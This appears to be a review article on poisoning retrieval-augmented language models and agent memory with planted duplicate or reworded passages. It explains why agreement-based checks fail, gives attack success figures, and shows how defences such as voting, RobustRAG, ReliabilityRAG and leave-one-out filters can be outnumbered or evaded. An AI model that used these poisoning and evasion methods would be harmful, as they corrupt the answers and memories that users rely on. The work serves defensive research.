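# Planted duplicate sources and the checks that trust agreement between sources

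## What does agreement between sources prove?

Corroboration is the support a claim gains when several sources state it and each learned it separately. Reporters, historians and courts have long relied on it. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) note in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that the newsroom's two-source rule counts independent sources, not publications. Software that runs on language models now applies a looser version of this test, and may treat a claim as reliable because many passages repeat it. This software answers questions from large collections of documents and saves facts for later use, often without anyone looking at each one. An *agreement check* is any rule that accepts a claim because enough sources or passages state it. An attacker who can publish text can try to satisfy such a check by planting many copies of one false claim.

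### How a claim reaches an answer, or a memory

Many of these systems use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a language model receives relevant passages before answering a question. The passages come from a *retrieval corpus*, a collection that may hold Wikipedia, news articles or a company's own files. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. An encoder turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector too, scores each passage by how close its vector is to the question's, and gives the model the k closest passages along with the question.

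Closeness measures only relevance. Suppose an invented company, Pellow Valves, began trading in 1987. If someone asks for its founding year, the retriever favours passages that mention Pellow Valves and a founding year, whether or not the year is correct. *The Price of Safety* (2026) makes the same point about the memories of AI agents, which retrieval ranks by similarity without checking trust, so a convincing planted text can rank as highly as a legitimate one. Repetition makes this worse even when nobody intends harm. *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026) warns that repeated passages can leave less room in the model's context for different, relevant ones.

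Some assistants also store what they read. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes memory as the ability to persist, organise and selectively recall information across interactions. The important step here is the system's decision whether to keep a claim. In *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a "memory writer" extracts candidate facts from a conversation, a document or a tool's output, and a gate then admits or rejects each one. A *knowledge entry* is a claim that is stored in such a memory or in a shared knowledge base, or is being considered for either.

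A false entry does more damage than a false passage that affects only one answer, because the system reuses the entry as a premise each time the subject comes up. Zhang and Li give the example of an entry that lists Alice's graduation year as 2015 when the year given in the conversation was 2012. The wrong entry is as relevant, new and recent as the right one would be, so rules that keep or discard entries by usefulness cannot distinguish them, and a better retriever only finds the wrong one more reliably. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents also store planted entries because they look like ordinary facts or past experiences and contain no suspicious command for a filter to catch. The study therefore recommends defending memory at the point when entries are written.

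### The usual checks

A *report* here is a document or passage that states a claim. The crudest check counts reports and accepts the claim that most of them state. A similar check accepts a claim once it has a set number of reports, such as three. Designers can count distinct sources instead, but then someone has to decide what counts as a source. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) leaves that decision to the application, so a source might be a news website or a single social media account. If each website counts as one source, an attacker can create five sources by registering five domain names.

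Voting is a little more elaborate. The system draws an answer from each source separately, then takes the commonest answer. Hwang and colleagues write the general form as

ŷ = argmax_u Σᵢ vᵢ · 1(ŷᵢ = u),

where ŷᵢ is the answer drawn from source i, vᵢ is that source's weight, and the indicator 1(·) equals one when the source gave answer u and zero otherwise. Equal weights make this an ordinary majority vote, which, Hwang and colleagues caution, works only when most of the retrieved documents are trustworthy. Their own system estimates the weights. It starts with equal ones, takes a vote on a set of test questions, scores each source by how often it sided with the winner, and repeats with the new weights. So the weights themselves rest on agreement, and a bloc of copies large enough to win the early votes would come out looking reliable.

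In some voting systems, every voter sees the same evidence. VOTE-RAG, from *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (2026), gives several instances of a language model the same question and documents, then takes the majority answer. The designers reason that if noise misleads one or two instances, the rest will outvote them. That seems right for random misreadings, but if the documents contain a false founding year, every instance sees it.

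The remaining option is to use a *judge*, a language model that reads the reports and decides whether to accept the claim. Metales and colleagues tested judges that read the reports received so far, at most ten, and decide again whenever the evidence changes. Zhang and Li's gate is a judge with a numerical threshold. A model scores how strongly the source text supports the candidate fact five times, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gate admits the fact if the average reaches 0.7. This guards against mistakes that the memory writer makes while extracting facts, but not against falsehoods in the source text, since an entry that repeats them still matches its source.

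### The arithmetic of independent reports

The mathematical case for trusting a majority dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as more voters join.

Unanimous agreement is easier to work out. Let a claim be either true or false, with even odds before any report arrives, and let each report be right with probability p. If the claim is true, k independent reports all state it with probability pᵏ. If it is false, they all state it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the claim is true:

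odds = (p / (1 − p))ᵏ.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) states the same result as a probability, 1/(1 + (q/p)ᵏ) with q = 1 − p. For p = 0.7, one report gives odds of 7 to 3, a probability of 0.70. Three reports give odds of 343 to 27, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of about 0.93.

This is why a rule like "accept after three reports" is appealing. If each report has an accuracy of 0.7, it takes at least three independent reports to raise the probability of an even-odds claim above 0.9. At an accuracy of 0.6, it takes six. The starting odds also matter, because each report multiplies them. A claim with a one in ten chance of being true reaches a probability of about 0.59 after three independent reports of accuracy 0.7.

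Independent agreement is even stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers, as with a founding year, because sources that err separately seldom make the same mistake. Assume that eleven years are equally likely at the outset and that a source that errs is equally likely to report any of the ten wrong ones. If three independent sources, each with an accuracy of 0.7, report the same year, the odds that it is correct are roughly 1,270 to 1.

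All of this depends on the sources being independent. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, they will repeat its claim whether or not the claim is true. Because the copies are equally likely to appear either way, they multiply the odds by one. If the first report has an accuracy of 0.7, the probability that the claim is true is still 0.70 after all three.

| Agreeing reports | Independent, p = 0.6 | Independent, p = 0.7 | Copies of one report, p = 0.7 |
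|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.845 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.771 | 0.927 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.884 | 0.986 | 0.700 |

If an ordinary source is right seven times in ten, a claim that rests on one such source has a 30% risk of error. A check that mistakes three copies of that source's report for three independent reports puts the risk at 7%. Even 30% is too low for a planted claim, because the attacker chose it for being false.

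Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, illustrates the difference with three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one case, the first has read the audited accounts, the second has payment data from the firm's banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other, all three rely on the same credit-rating report, though each makes a different, lengthy argument from it. The count is three to zero in both cases. Bara calls the shared source an "evidence root". A plainer term is *origin*, the observation or document from which a report's support for the claim derives. A report's *provenance* is a record of where it came from and what it was derived from. Without provenance, an aggregator may be unable to tell these cases apart, because, as Bara proves, no rule that uses only the reports can be right about both copies and independent confirmations.

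Copying can overturn a mostly correct majority vote, even without malice. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009) give a small example in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*. Three independent sources list the employers of five researchers. One source has all five right, and a vote among the three gets four right and ties on the fifth. Then two more sources join, both copying the least accurate of the first three, and one adds an error of its own. The vote now matches the copied source on every researcher and gets three of the five wrong.

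Sources that don't copy each other may still not be independent. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls it a tempting mistake to treat votes as statistically independent merely because no voter influences another. Shared evidence also makes votes correlated, so three writers who have never met will all misdate Pellow Valves if they rely on the same misprinted trade directory. As Sasahara and colleagues observe, a panel that is unanimously wrong looks the same from its verdicts as one that is unanimously right, and correlated errors make unanimous mistakes more common.

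### Wording, derivation, gathering and truth

Much confusion about corroboration comes from running together four properties that Metales and colleagues keep apart. They are easiest to see with Pellow Valves.

Two texts can have similar wording even if neither writer saw the other's work. Suppose one journalist looks up Pellow Valves in the commercial register, another telephones the founder, and both write that the company "opened for business in 1987". A program that searches for *near-duplicates*, texts that share most of their wording, might well link two short notices like these.

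One report derives from another if it was produced from it. The two often have similar wording, as when newspapers reprint an agency story, but a translation or a thorough paraphrase shares few phrases with its original.

Two reports can share a source even when neither is derived from the other. For example, two trade magazines may write up Pellow's history without reading each other, but both take the year from the company's press release. The odds formula applies only to *independent reports*, which are based on information that people gathered separately, so that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely.

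Whether sources are independent is a separate question from whether they are correct. The founder can misremember and the register can contain a typing error, so two separately gathered reports can both be wrong, while a copy of a correct article is correct. Accuracy also makes copying harder to detect. Berti-Equille and colleagues point out that accurate sources agree because they are accurate, so a detector that measures only overlap would wrongly flag them as copying.

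Suppose an attacker wants assistants to answer 1947, which is false. The attacker writes one article with that year and posts it on five websites. Each posting is a *planted copy*. If the attacker has a language model rewrite the article for each site, the reworded copies are still planted copies, because they all originate in the attacker's invention. In *collusion*, two separate publishers agree to say 1947, and each writes an article from scratch, one describing an anniversary dinner and the other an old catalogue. Neither text derives from the other, so there is no copying to detect, but the errors are fully dependent because the publishers agreed on the year.

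### The attacker

The attacker considered below can add documents to the corpus but cannot alter or delete existing ones or change the language model. Zou and colleagues assume a weaker attacker in one respect, because theirs also cannot read the corpus or query the model. Their attacker picks a target question and a target answer (for example, that Tim Cook is the head of OpenAI) and inserts a few texts for each question. The attacker knows nothing about the retriever in the harder variant, but can inspect its parameters in the easier one, where the retriever is a public model. The usual measure of damage is the *attack success rate*, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer.

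An attacker can easily get documents into a corpus. Someone can post fake news or run a website that a crawler will visit, and an insider can upload files to a company's private collection. Someone can also edit a Wikipedia page, and the false text enters the corpus when the operator next collects it. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents in this way. Because the genuine reports remain in the corpus, the planted ones have to outnumber or outrank them. This is easy when the target is a firm like Pellow Valves, which has perhaps two genuine pages about it.

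Computer scientists met a version of this problem earlier, with computers instead of documents. Peer-to-peer networks guard against hostile computers by giving the same job to several machines. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) showed that one party can defeat this by posing as many. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the resources and coordination of everyone involved. Bara applies the idea to evidence, where a trustworthy register of identities would not be enough because real and distinct parties can all repeat information from the same source in good faith.

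## How do planted passages win a vote among retrieved passages?

To win a vote, an attacker only has to outnumber the genuine reports among the passages retrieved for one question, not in the whole corpus. Zou and colleagues tested such an attack, PoisonedRAG, in a paper posted in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. When they added five texts per target question to a corpus of nearly 2.7 million passages, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions.

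### What a planted passage has to achieve

For a planted passage to work, the retriever must select it for the target question, and it must lead the model to the target answer. Zou and colleagues require the passage to produce that answer when the model reads it alone, reasoning that it will then also steer the model toward that answer when read with other passages.

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only restates the question matches it very closely but contains no answer, while a false statement alone may rank below genuine passages that match the question better. Zou and colleagues tested texts that met only one condition on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. Texts written only for retrieval filled every place in the results but succeeded on just 3% of questions. Texts with only the false statement filled 48% of the places and succeeded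 on 69% of questions. Texts that met both conditions filled 96% of the places and succeeded on 97% of questions.

The main experiment also used HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, and MS-MARCO, which draws on web pages from Bing. The researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and had GPT-4 write a wrong answer to each. The retriever returned five passages for each question, and Google's PaLM 2 answered from them. In these results, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever.

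| Question set | Passages in corpus | Correct answers without attack | Top-five places taken by planted passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 89% | 91% |

Access to the retriever's parameters did not improve the attack's success, with rates of 97%, 94% and 90%. A bigger corpus did not protect against the attack either. When the researchers put the same questions to a chatbot built on 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of them, as one would expect. Planted passages compete only with the passages that best match the question, and most of the extra passages are about something else.

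These rates may be slightly too high, because Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the target answer appeared anywhere in the response. They counted one response that credited the wrong composer with *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then named the right one. When the researchers read the responses themselves, the success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. The eight language models they tested are also several generations old, so the results are better evidence about retrieval than about how a current model handles conflicting passages.

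An operator who checks quality on a random sample of questions would probably not notice the attack. Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned Natural Questions system 1,000 questions that the attack did not target. Planted passages appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

### Counting the places

Let N be the number of planted passages for a question and k the number of passages the retriever returns. If the planted passages outrank all others, they fill all k places when N is at least k, and N places otherwise. With five planted and five returned, no genuine passage reaches the model, so a vote counts only planted ones. With the same five planted, a retriever that returns ten passages includes five genuine ones, and one that returns fifty includes forty-five.

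Extra places among the retrieved passages help only if the passages that fill them state the answer, and many don't. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) retrieved passages with Google Search for three sets of factual questions and checked how many contained the correct answer word for word. On average, 31% did for Natural Questions, 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA.

A passage without an answer casts no vote, so planted passages can win with far fewer than half the places. Suppose that 31% of the genuine passages state the right answer and the rest abstain. The planted passages then win when

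N > 0.31 × (k − N).

| Passages returned | Share taken by five planted passages | Planted passages needed for over half the places | Planted passages needed to outvote the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 50% | 6 | 3 |
| 50 | 10% | 26 | 12 |

On these averages, five planted passages would easily outvote the one or two genuine passages that oppose them in a top ten, but would lose to the about fourteen in a top fifty. The attacker can respond by planting twelve. Fewer are enough for an obscure subject. Pellow Valves, for example, has two genuine pages, so three planted passages outvote them whether the retriever returns five passages or fifty.

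All this assumes that the system counts votes. When the model instead reads all the passages together, planted passages can determine its answer even when they are a minority. Zou and colleagues tried retrieving fifty passages as a defence. Five planted passages made up a tenth of what the model read, but the attack succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. The success rate rose when they planted more.

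The effect is plainer in a smaller test, where Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. These are the attack success rates:

| Planted passages among five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

A single planted passage among five was enough for about half the questions, probably because the four genuine passages often had no information about the answer and the attacker wrote the planted one to address the question directly. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question and outperforms earlier attacks. An attacker therefore needs several planted passages mainly when the system takes a vote, which is an argument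 for voting.

Some of the failed attacks show other obstacles for the attacker. Asked who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?", GPT-4 answered correctly when given both a genuine passage and a planted one. In another case, the planted text about a chemical ion mentioned its usual name in passing, and the model gave that name. Models have already learned a good deal about carols and common ions from training, but they would have much less to rely on for a question about Pellow Valves.

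Zou and colleagues tested three other defences. The first reworded the question before the search, so that passages written for the original wording might not match it. This lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect, because no two planted texts were identical. A filter for unnatural text, which scores how hard a passage is for a language model to predict, could not remove most planted passages without also discarding many genuine ones.

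### Early voting defences

In 2023, before PoisonedRAG appeared, Pan and colleagues suggested a defence that takes a majority vote over answers from different documents. Weller, Khan and colleagues report in a later revision of *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2022) that this brought only minor gains. Such a vote fails if most of the documents it counts support the false answer.

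Weller and colleagues tried to draw on more evidence instead. They reasoned that an attacker who changes Barack Obama's birthplace on his own Wikipedia page may overlook his mother's page, which also gives it. A language model writes about ten varied questions that should all have the same answer as the original, and the system retrieves 100 passages for each. It counts a predicted answer as confident if more than five retrieved passages contain it. If the answer to the original question is confident, the system keeps it. Otherwise it takes a majority vote among the confident answers to the varied questions.

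To test this, Weller and colleagues replaced the correct answer throughout whole Wikipedia pages with another of the same kind, such as one date with another. They used only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Altering one page cut accuracy on Natural Questions from 100% to about 50% for one of their two models. The new method helped at every level of poisoning. Its largest gain was on TriviaQA, where it answered 33.2% of questions correctly, against 13.8% for the baseline, when the attack covered every passage retrieved for the original question. But of 20 correct answers the researchers examined at this level of poisoning, 65% came from the model's own knowledge rather than from better evidence, and the rest were alternative names the attack had failed to replace.

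The method has no formal guarantee, and its redundancy check also relies on agreement between passages. If five planted passages give the year as 1947, the system is not confident in an answer, so it uses the varied questions. A sixth makes it confident in the false year, so it skips those questions. Weller and colleagues did not test this, because they altered existing pages rather than adding new ones. They warn that the defence will work less well for subjects that few pages mention.

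### Separate answers and a guaranteed margin

In an ordinary system, one planted passage can influence how the model reads all the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, RobustRAG, that prevents this by having the model answer separately from each retrieved passage or group of passages. The system then combines the answers using a rule that limits how much each can contribute.

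For a multiple-choice question, the rule can be a plain majority vote. Suppose the attacker controls k′ of the k passages the retriever returns. In the worst case, the planted passages push out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones, leaving k − k′ genuine passages. If the most common answer from those leads the runner-up by more than k′ votes, the attacker cannot change the outcome, because the planted passages add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. Xiang and colleagues can therefore certify the answer without knowing what the planted passages contain.

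If three of ten retrieved passages about Pellow Valves are planted, seven are genuine. If four of the genuine passages give 1987 and the other three don't mention a year, 1987 wins by four votes to three even when every planted passage gives 1947. If only three give 1987, the planted passages can force a tie, and the guarantee no longer holds. With only two genuine pages about the company, the guarantee covers one planted passage but not two.

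Free-form answers are harder to count, since "1987" and "the firm opened in 1987" should count as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold and asks the model to answer from those instead of the passages. If the threshold is three, two planted passages cannot get "1947" onto the list, but three can. The list is alphabetical and omits the counts, so a false year with three votes is presented the same way as a true year with seven.

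A second version, for longer texts, works one word or word fragment at a time. The model predicts the next one from each group of passages, and the system adds up each candidate's probabilities across the groups. Each group's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which caps its influence. When the leading candidate's margin is too small, the system uses the model's prediction without any passages.

Larger groups let the model combine information from several passages, but they also let an attacker win the vote with fewer planted passages. Suppose the ten passages form five pairs, and the attacker gets one planted passage into each of three pairs. If each one changes its pair's answer, the attacker wins three of the five votes with only three of the ten passages. With all ten in one group, the system is ordinary RAG again, and one planted passage may be enough to change the final answer.

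On RealtimeQA, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, and Xiang and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 38%. An undefended system answered 69% correctly, with none certified. RobustRAG cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG and of planted commands to the model from over 90% to around 10%. These are good results, but the evaluation mostly tests one planted passage among ten. Xiang and colleagues defend this choice for web search, where an attacker would struggle to capture most of the top results. PoisonedRAG captured nearly all of the top results in a corpus where passages were ranked by similarity alone.

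Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the genuine passages containing useful information must outnumber the planted ones. Otherwise, even a person who had only the passages to go on could not find the right answer.

### The largest set that agrees

ReliabilityRAG also begins with a separate answer from each passage, but it compares the answers in pairs. It drops passages from which the model could not answer. A second model, trained to detect contradictions, then checks each pair of answers, and the system links any two passages whose answers contradict each other. It then searches for the largest set of passages with no links between them and gives only that set to the language model for the final answer.

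Rank matters only when two sets of agreeing passages are equally large. Suppose the system retrieves five passages about Pellow Valves. The top two are planted and give the year as 1947, and the other three are genuine and give it as 1987. The system keeps the three genuine passages, despite their lower rank. If one of those three doesn't mention the year, the sets tie at two each. The system then picks the set with the higher-ranked passages and answers 1947.

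Shen and colleagues prove that, with a perfect contradiction detector, the largest consistent set of passages is exactly the genuine set if fewer than half the passages are planted. If four of ten relevant passages are planted, the six genuine ones win. If five are planted, the sets tie and rank decides, and if six are planted, the planted set wins. The proof also assumes that genuine passages never contradict one another. If two of six genuine passages misreport the year as 1988, only four give the correct year, 1987, and four planted passages can tie with them.

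The other guarantee allows for detector errors. If an attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages, the chance that a planted passage gets into the chosen set falls exponentially as the number of passages grows. But the theorem applies only when there are enough passages, and the false-alarm rate it allows between genuine passages falls as their number rises, from about 6% with eight to about 3% with sixteen.

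Shen and colleagues simulated the defence with the smaller numbers of passages that real systems use. They assumed that the detector wrongly finds a contradiction in 5% of genuine pairs and misses 20% or 40% of the contradictions between genuine and planted passages. The defence worked with up to about three planted passages out of ten, or seven out of twenty. The theorem does not cover error rates this high at these sizes, so the simulations are better evidence for everyday use.

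Both the proof and the simulations assume that the detector's errors are independent across pairs, which is doubtful when the planted passages are copies. If the detector misses the contradiction between a genuine passage and one planted text, it will probably miss it again for four rewordings of that text. The attacker's copies would then enter the genuine set together.

These bounds count only relevant passages, so the limits are tighter than they sound. If only 31% of genuine passages state the answer, a top ten with two planted passages has on average about 2.5 genuine ones that state it. With three planted, the average is about 2.2, so the planted passages outnumber them. A limit of "fewer than half" therefore allows only two planted passages among the ten retrieved, even with a perfect detector.

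To study several planted passages at once, Shen and colleagues removed this difficulty by replacing the passages that lacked the correct answer with rewordings of passages that contained it. On RealtimeQA, with four of the ten passages under attack, ReliabilityRAG still answered about 52% of questions correctly, against about 26% for RobustRAG. The comparison is fair to both systems, but some of the passages in the genuine majority were reworded copies. The test shows how well ReliabilityRAG finds the larger group of agreeing passages, but it provides little evidence about whether that group should be believed.

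Searching every possible set becomes too slow for long lists of results, so ReliabilityRAG has a sampling version for them, and here rank carries actual weight. In each of twenty rounds the system draws two passages at random, favouring those near the top, and gets an answer from the pair. It then looks for the largest consistent set among the twenty answers. In the tests, each passage had 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. If the planted passages hold a share η of the total weight, both draws in a round are genuine with probability

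(1 − η)².

If the final step needs a majority of untainted rounds, this probability must exceed one half, which requires η to be below about 29%. The rank of the planted passages then matters more than their number. Among fifty passages, the five lowest-ranked together have about 0.4% of the weight, while the first alone has 10%. If only the first passage is planted, Shen and colleagues' formula limits the chance of too few untainted rounds to about 2%. If the top two are planted, that limit rises to 38%. With the top three it is 97%, which is too high to give any assurance, and with the top four η is no longer below 29%.

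In tests with a single planted passage, success also depended on rank. On RealtimeQA, a passage containing a command to the model succeeded about 22% of the time when ranked first and about 1% when ranked fiftieth. When the passage ranked first, the attack succeeded more often against ReliabilityRAG than against RobustRAG.

The two research groups disagree about whether rank deserves this trust. Xiang and colleagues ignore it because attackers can manipulate it, while Shen and colleagues rely on it because search companies have worked for more than two decades to resist such manipulation. That argument is reasonable for Google's own ranking, but in their experiments Shen and colleagues reordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance, then placed the planted passages at positions they chose. PoisonedRAG passages are written to score well on relevance. In a company's private collection,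 where similarity to the question alone sets the order, a preference for high rank would tend to favour the attacker.

A-MemGuard (2025) protects an assistant's memory by comparing related entries. If such a comparison flags the entry that disagrees with the rest, it also needs honest entries to outnumber planted ones. For example, one planted entry that dates Pellow Valves to 1947 stands out among three correct entries that give 1987. But if the assistant has read three planted copies in separate sessions, it may have stored 1947 three times, and a single correct entry would then look like the anomaly.

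### Removing one passage at a time

A defence can also look for passages that have too much influence on the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, published in July 2026, combine such a test with a retriever trained to rank false passages lower. The model first answers from all k passages, then answers again k times, with a different passage missing each time. Each passage gets the score

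A = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH),

where s measures how similar the answer without the passage is to the original answer, and ΔH is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. The system discards the passage with the highest score and answers from the rest. With five passages, this takes six runs of the model before the final answer.

If one passage containing 1947 has changed the model's answer, removing it restores 1987. The similarity s drops, the score rises, and the system identifies that passage. Kumar and colleagues measured an attack success rate of zero in every test on Natural Questions that used this filter. However, the attack succeeded on only 3% to 10% of questions without a defence, and they did not test the filter against PoisonedRAG. Their main experiments also put at most one planted passage among those retrieved.

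This test misses planted passages that support one another. Suppose the five results include three planted copies that give the year as 1947, one genuine passage that gives 1987 and one that doesn't mention the year. Removing any one copy leaves two others that give 1947, so the answer stays the same, s stays near 1, and the copy's score stays near zero. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a single round of removals cannot detect such groups.

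Judging by the scoring formula, the system could discard the genuine passage, the only one with the correct year, which would be worse than a missed detection. Removing it also leaves the answer at 1947, but takes away the only evidence against that year, so the model may become more certain. That raises ΔH and could give the genuine passage the highest score of the five.

A test that removes one passage at a time is less likely to detect a large group of planted passages than a small one. Suppose a model gives the majority answer. If the planted answer, 1947, leads 1987 by three passages to two, removing one planted passage produces a tie, which the test may detect. If it leads by four to one, removing any single passage leaves the model's answer unchanged.

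Kumar and colleagues propose repeating the test after each removal, hoping to remove the planted passages one at a time. They have released code to try this with two to four planted passages but have no results yet, and they expect it to close only part of the gap. Repeating the test can help only if the first passage it removes is a planted one. Removing all three copies at once would expose them, but the system would have to know which three to remove. Trying every group of three would take 10 runs of the model for five passages, 120 for ten and 19,600 for fifty. A filter that grouped passages by similar wording could shorten the search if the copies still resembled one another.

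## Can planted copies be recognised from their text?

A program can find word-for-word copies quickly and with few mistakes. Reworded copies are much harder to find because they share only a subject and an answer, which honest reports also share. A filter strict enough to catch most rewordings also discards honest passages.

### Shared wording

The standard test for near-duplicates cuts each text into *shingles*, overlapping runs of a few consecutive words. With three-word shingles, "Pellow Valves opened for business" becomes "Pellow Valves opened", "Valves opened for" and "opened for business". The *Jaccard overlap* of two texts is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles in the two together:

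J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The score is 0 when the texts share no shingles and 1 when their shingles are all the same. A cruder version compares single words and ignores their order.

Suppose the planted article contains the sentence "Pellow Valves opened for business in 1947 in a small workshop", and a language model rewords it as "In 1947 Pellow Valves began trading from a small workshop". The two sentences share only the shingle "a small workshop". The last row below shows an honest sentence that happens to match the planted one except that its year is 1987.

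| Compared with the planted sentence | Shared shingles | Shingle overlap | Single-word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 9 of 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewording, also giving 1947 | 1 of 16 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Honest sentence giving 1987 | 6 of 12 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

A filter that links texts with a single-word overlap of at least 0.60 would catch the verbatim copy and miss the rewording. It would also link the honest sentence to the planted one, although they contradict each other. Such a match is less common between longer passages, but the overlap still depends on phrasing, and changing a year barely affects it.

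Comparing every pair of passages is impractical in a large corpus. The 2.7 million passages of Natural Questions form about 3.6 trillion pairs. *MinHash*, which Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s for the AltaVista search engine, replaces each text with a short list of numbers. For each number in the list, a different hash function turns every shingle in the text into an effectively random number, and the program keeps the smallest. Every shingle in the two texts combined is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the two minima match only if that shingle is in both, so the chance of a match is J. With 100 hash functions, the share of matching minima estimates J with a standard error of at most 0.05.

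The program can then divide the 100 numbers into 20 bands of five and compare only texts that match on a whole band. Two texts do so with probability

1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰.

The chance that the program compares two texts is over 99.9% at an overlap of 0.8. For the reworded sentence, with an overlap of 1/16, it is about 0.002%.

### Shared meaning

A filter can also compare the vectors that represent the passages' meaning. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*,

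cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Rewording a passage changes its meaning very little, so reworded copies stay close together. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, measured an average similarity of 0.976 among planted passages for MS-MARCO and 0.309 among honest ones. That gap is probably wider than an operator should expect. For each question, only one of their honest passages contained the answer and the others were loosely related, so they had little reason to resemble one another.

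*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, July 2026) provides a harder test. For each of 3,145 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a language model wrote six differently worded passages supporting the same wrong answer. A second model checked the sets, and 2,982 passed. The average single-word overlap between two passages in a set is 0.32, and the highest is 0.60. For 500 of the questions, Lee and Kim also made sets of six nearly identical passages, then ran filters on both kinds of set.

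| Filter links passages with | Identical sets caught | Varied sets caught | Honest pairs on the same topic wrongly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The 0% is partly due to an earlier screening step, which had already limited the overlap within each set to 0.6. The result is still realistic, because an attacker can measure word overlap as easily as a defender can. A lower threshold would catch some of the varied sets, but without a false-alarm rate for word overlap, we can't tell how many false alarms it would raise.

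The false-alarm rates for cosine similarity understate the number of false alarms in use, because they apply to single pairs, while the detection rates apply to whole sets of six. Ten honest passages on one topic form 45 pairs, of which a filter set at 0.90 would wrongly link about five, and one set at 0.95 would link 0.8 on average. If a system answers 1,000 such questions and an attacker has targeted one, the filter set at 0.95 has an 86% chance of catching the planted set but would also wrongly link about 800 honest pairs.

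### Varied copies mislead more often

Lee and Kim also tested how a model responds without a filter. They gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, ten passages for each of the 500 questions. Six were planted, two supported the correct answer and two were filler.

| Model's response | Six identical copies | Six varied copies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
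| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Varied copies produced the attacker's answer almost six times as often as identical copies. The difference of 18.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 22.4) is unlikely to be due to chance. Identical copies still did a lot of damage. Without an attack, the same model answered 44% to 47% of questions correctly on the full benchmark, depending on the retriever.

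Lee and Kim describe the varied passages as seemingly independent evidence, and the model may have treated them that way. The varied passages could also have been more persuasive because six different texts give the attacker six chances to state the wrong answer clearly, while identical copies give only one. The texts were uneven in this respect. Lee and Kim examined 100 of the released sets by hand, and only 76 met their strict standard of support for the wrong answer. The scoring also required an exact match with the attacker's answer, so some of the "other" answers may have been the same answer phrased differently. The experiment used one model and one fixed mix of passages, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Under any of them, a filter that removes only identical copies removes the planted passages least likely to produce the attacker's answer.

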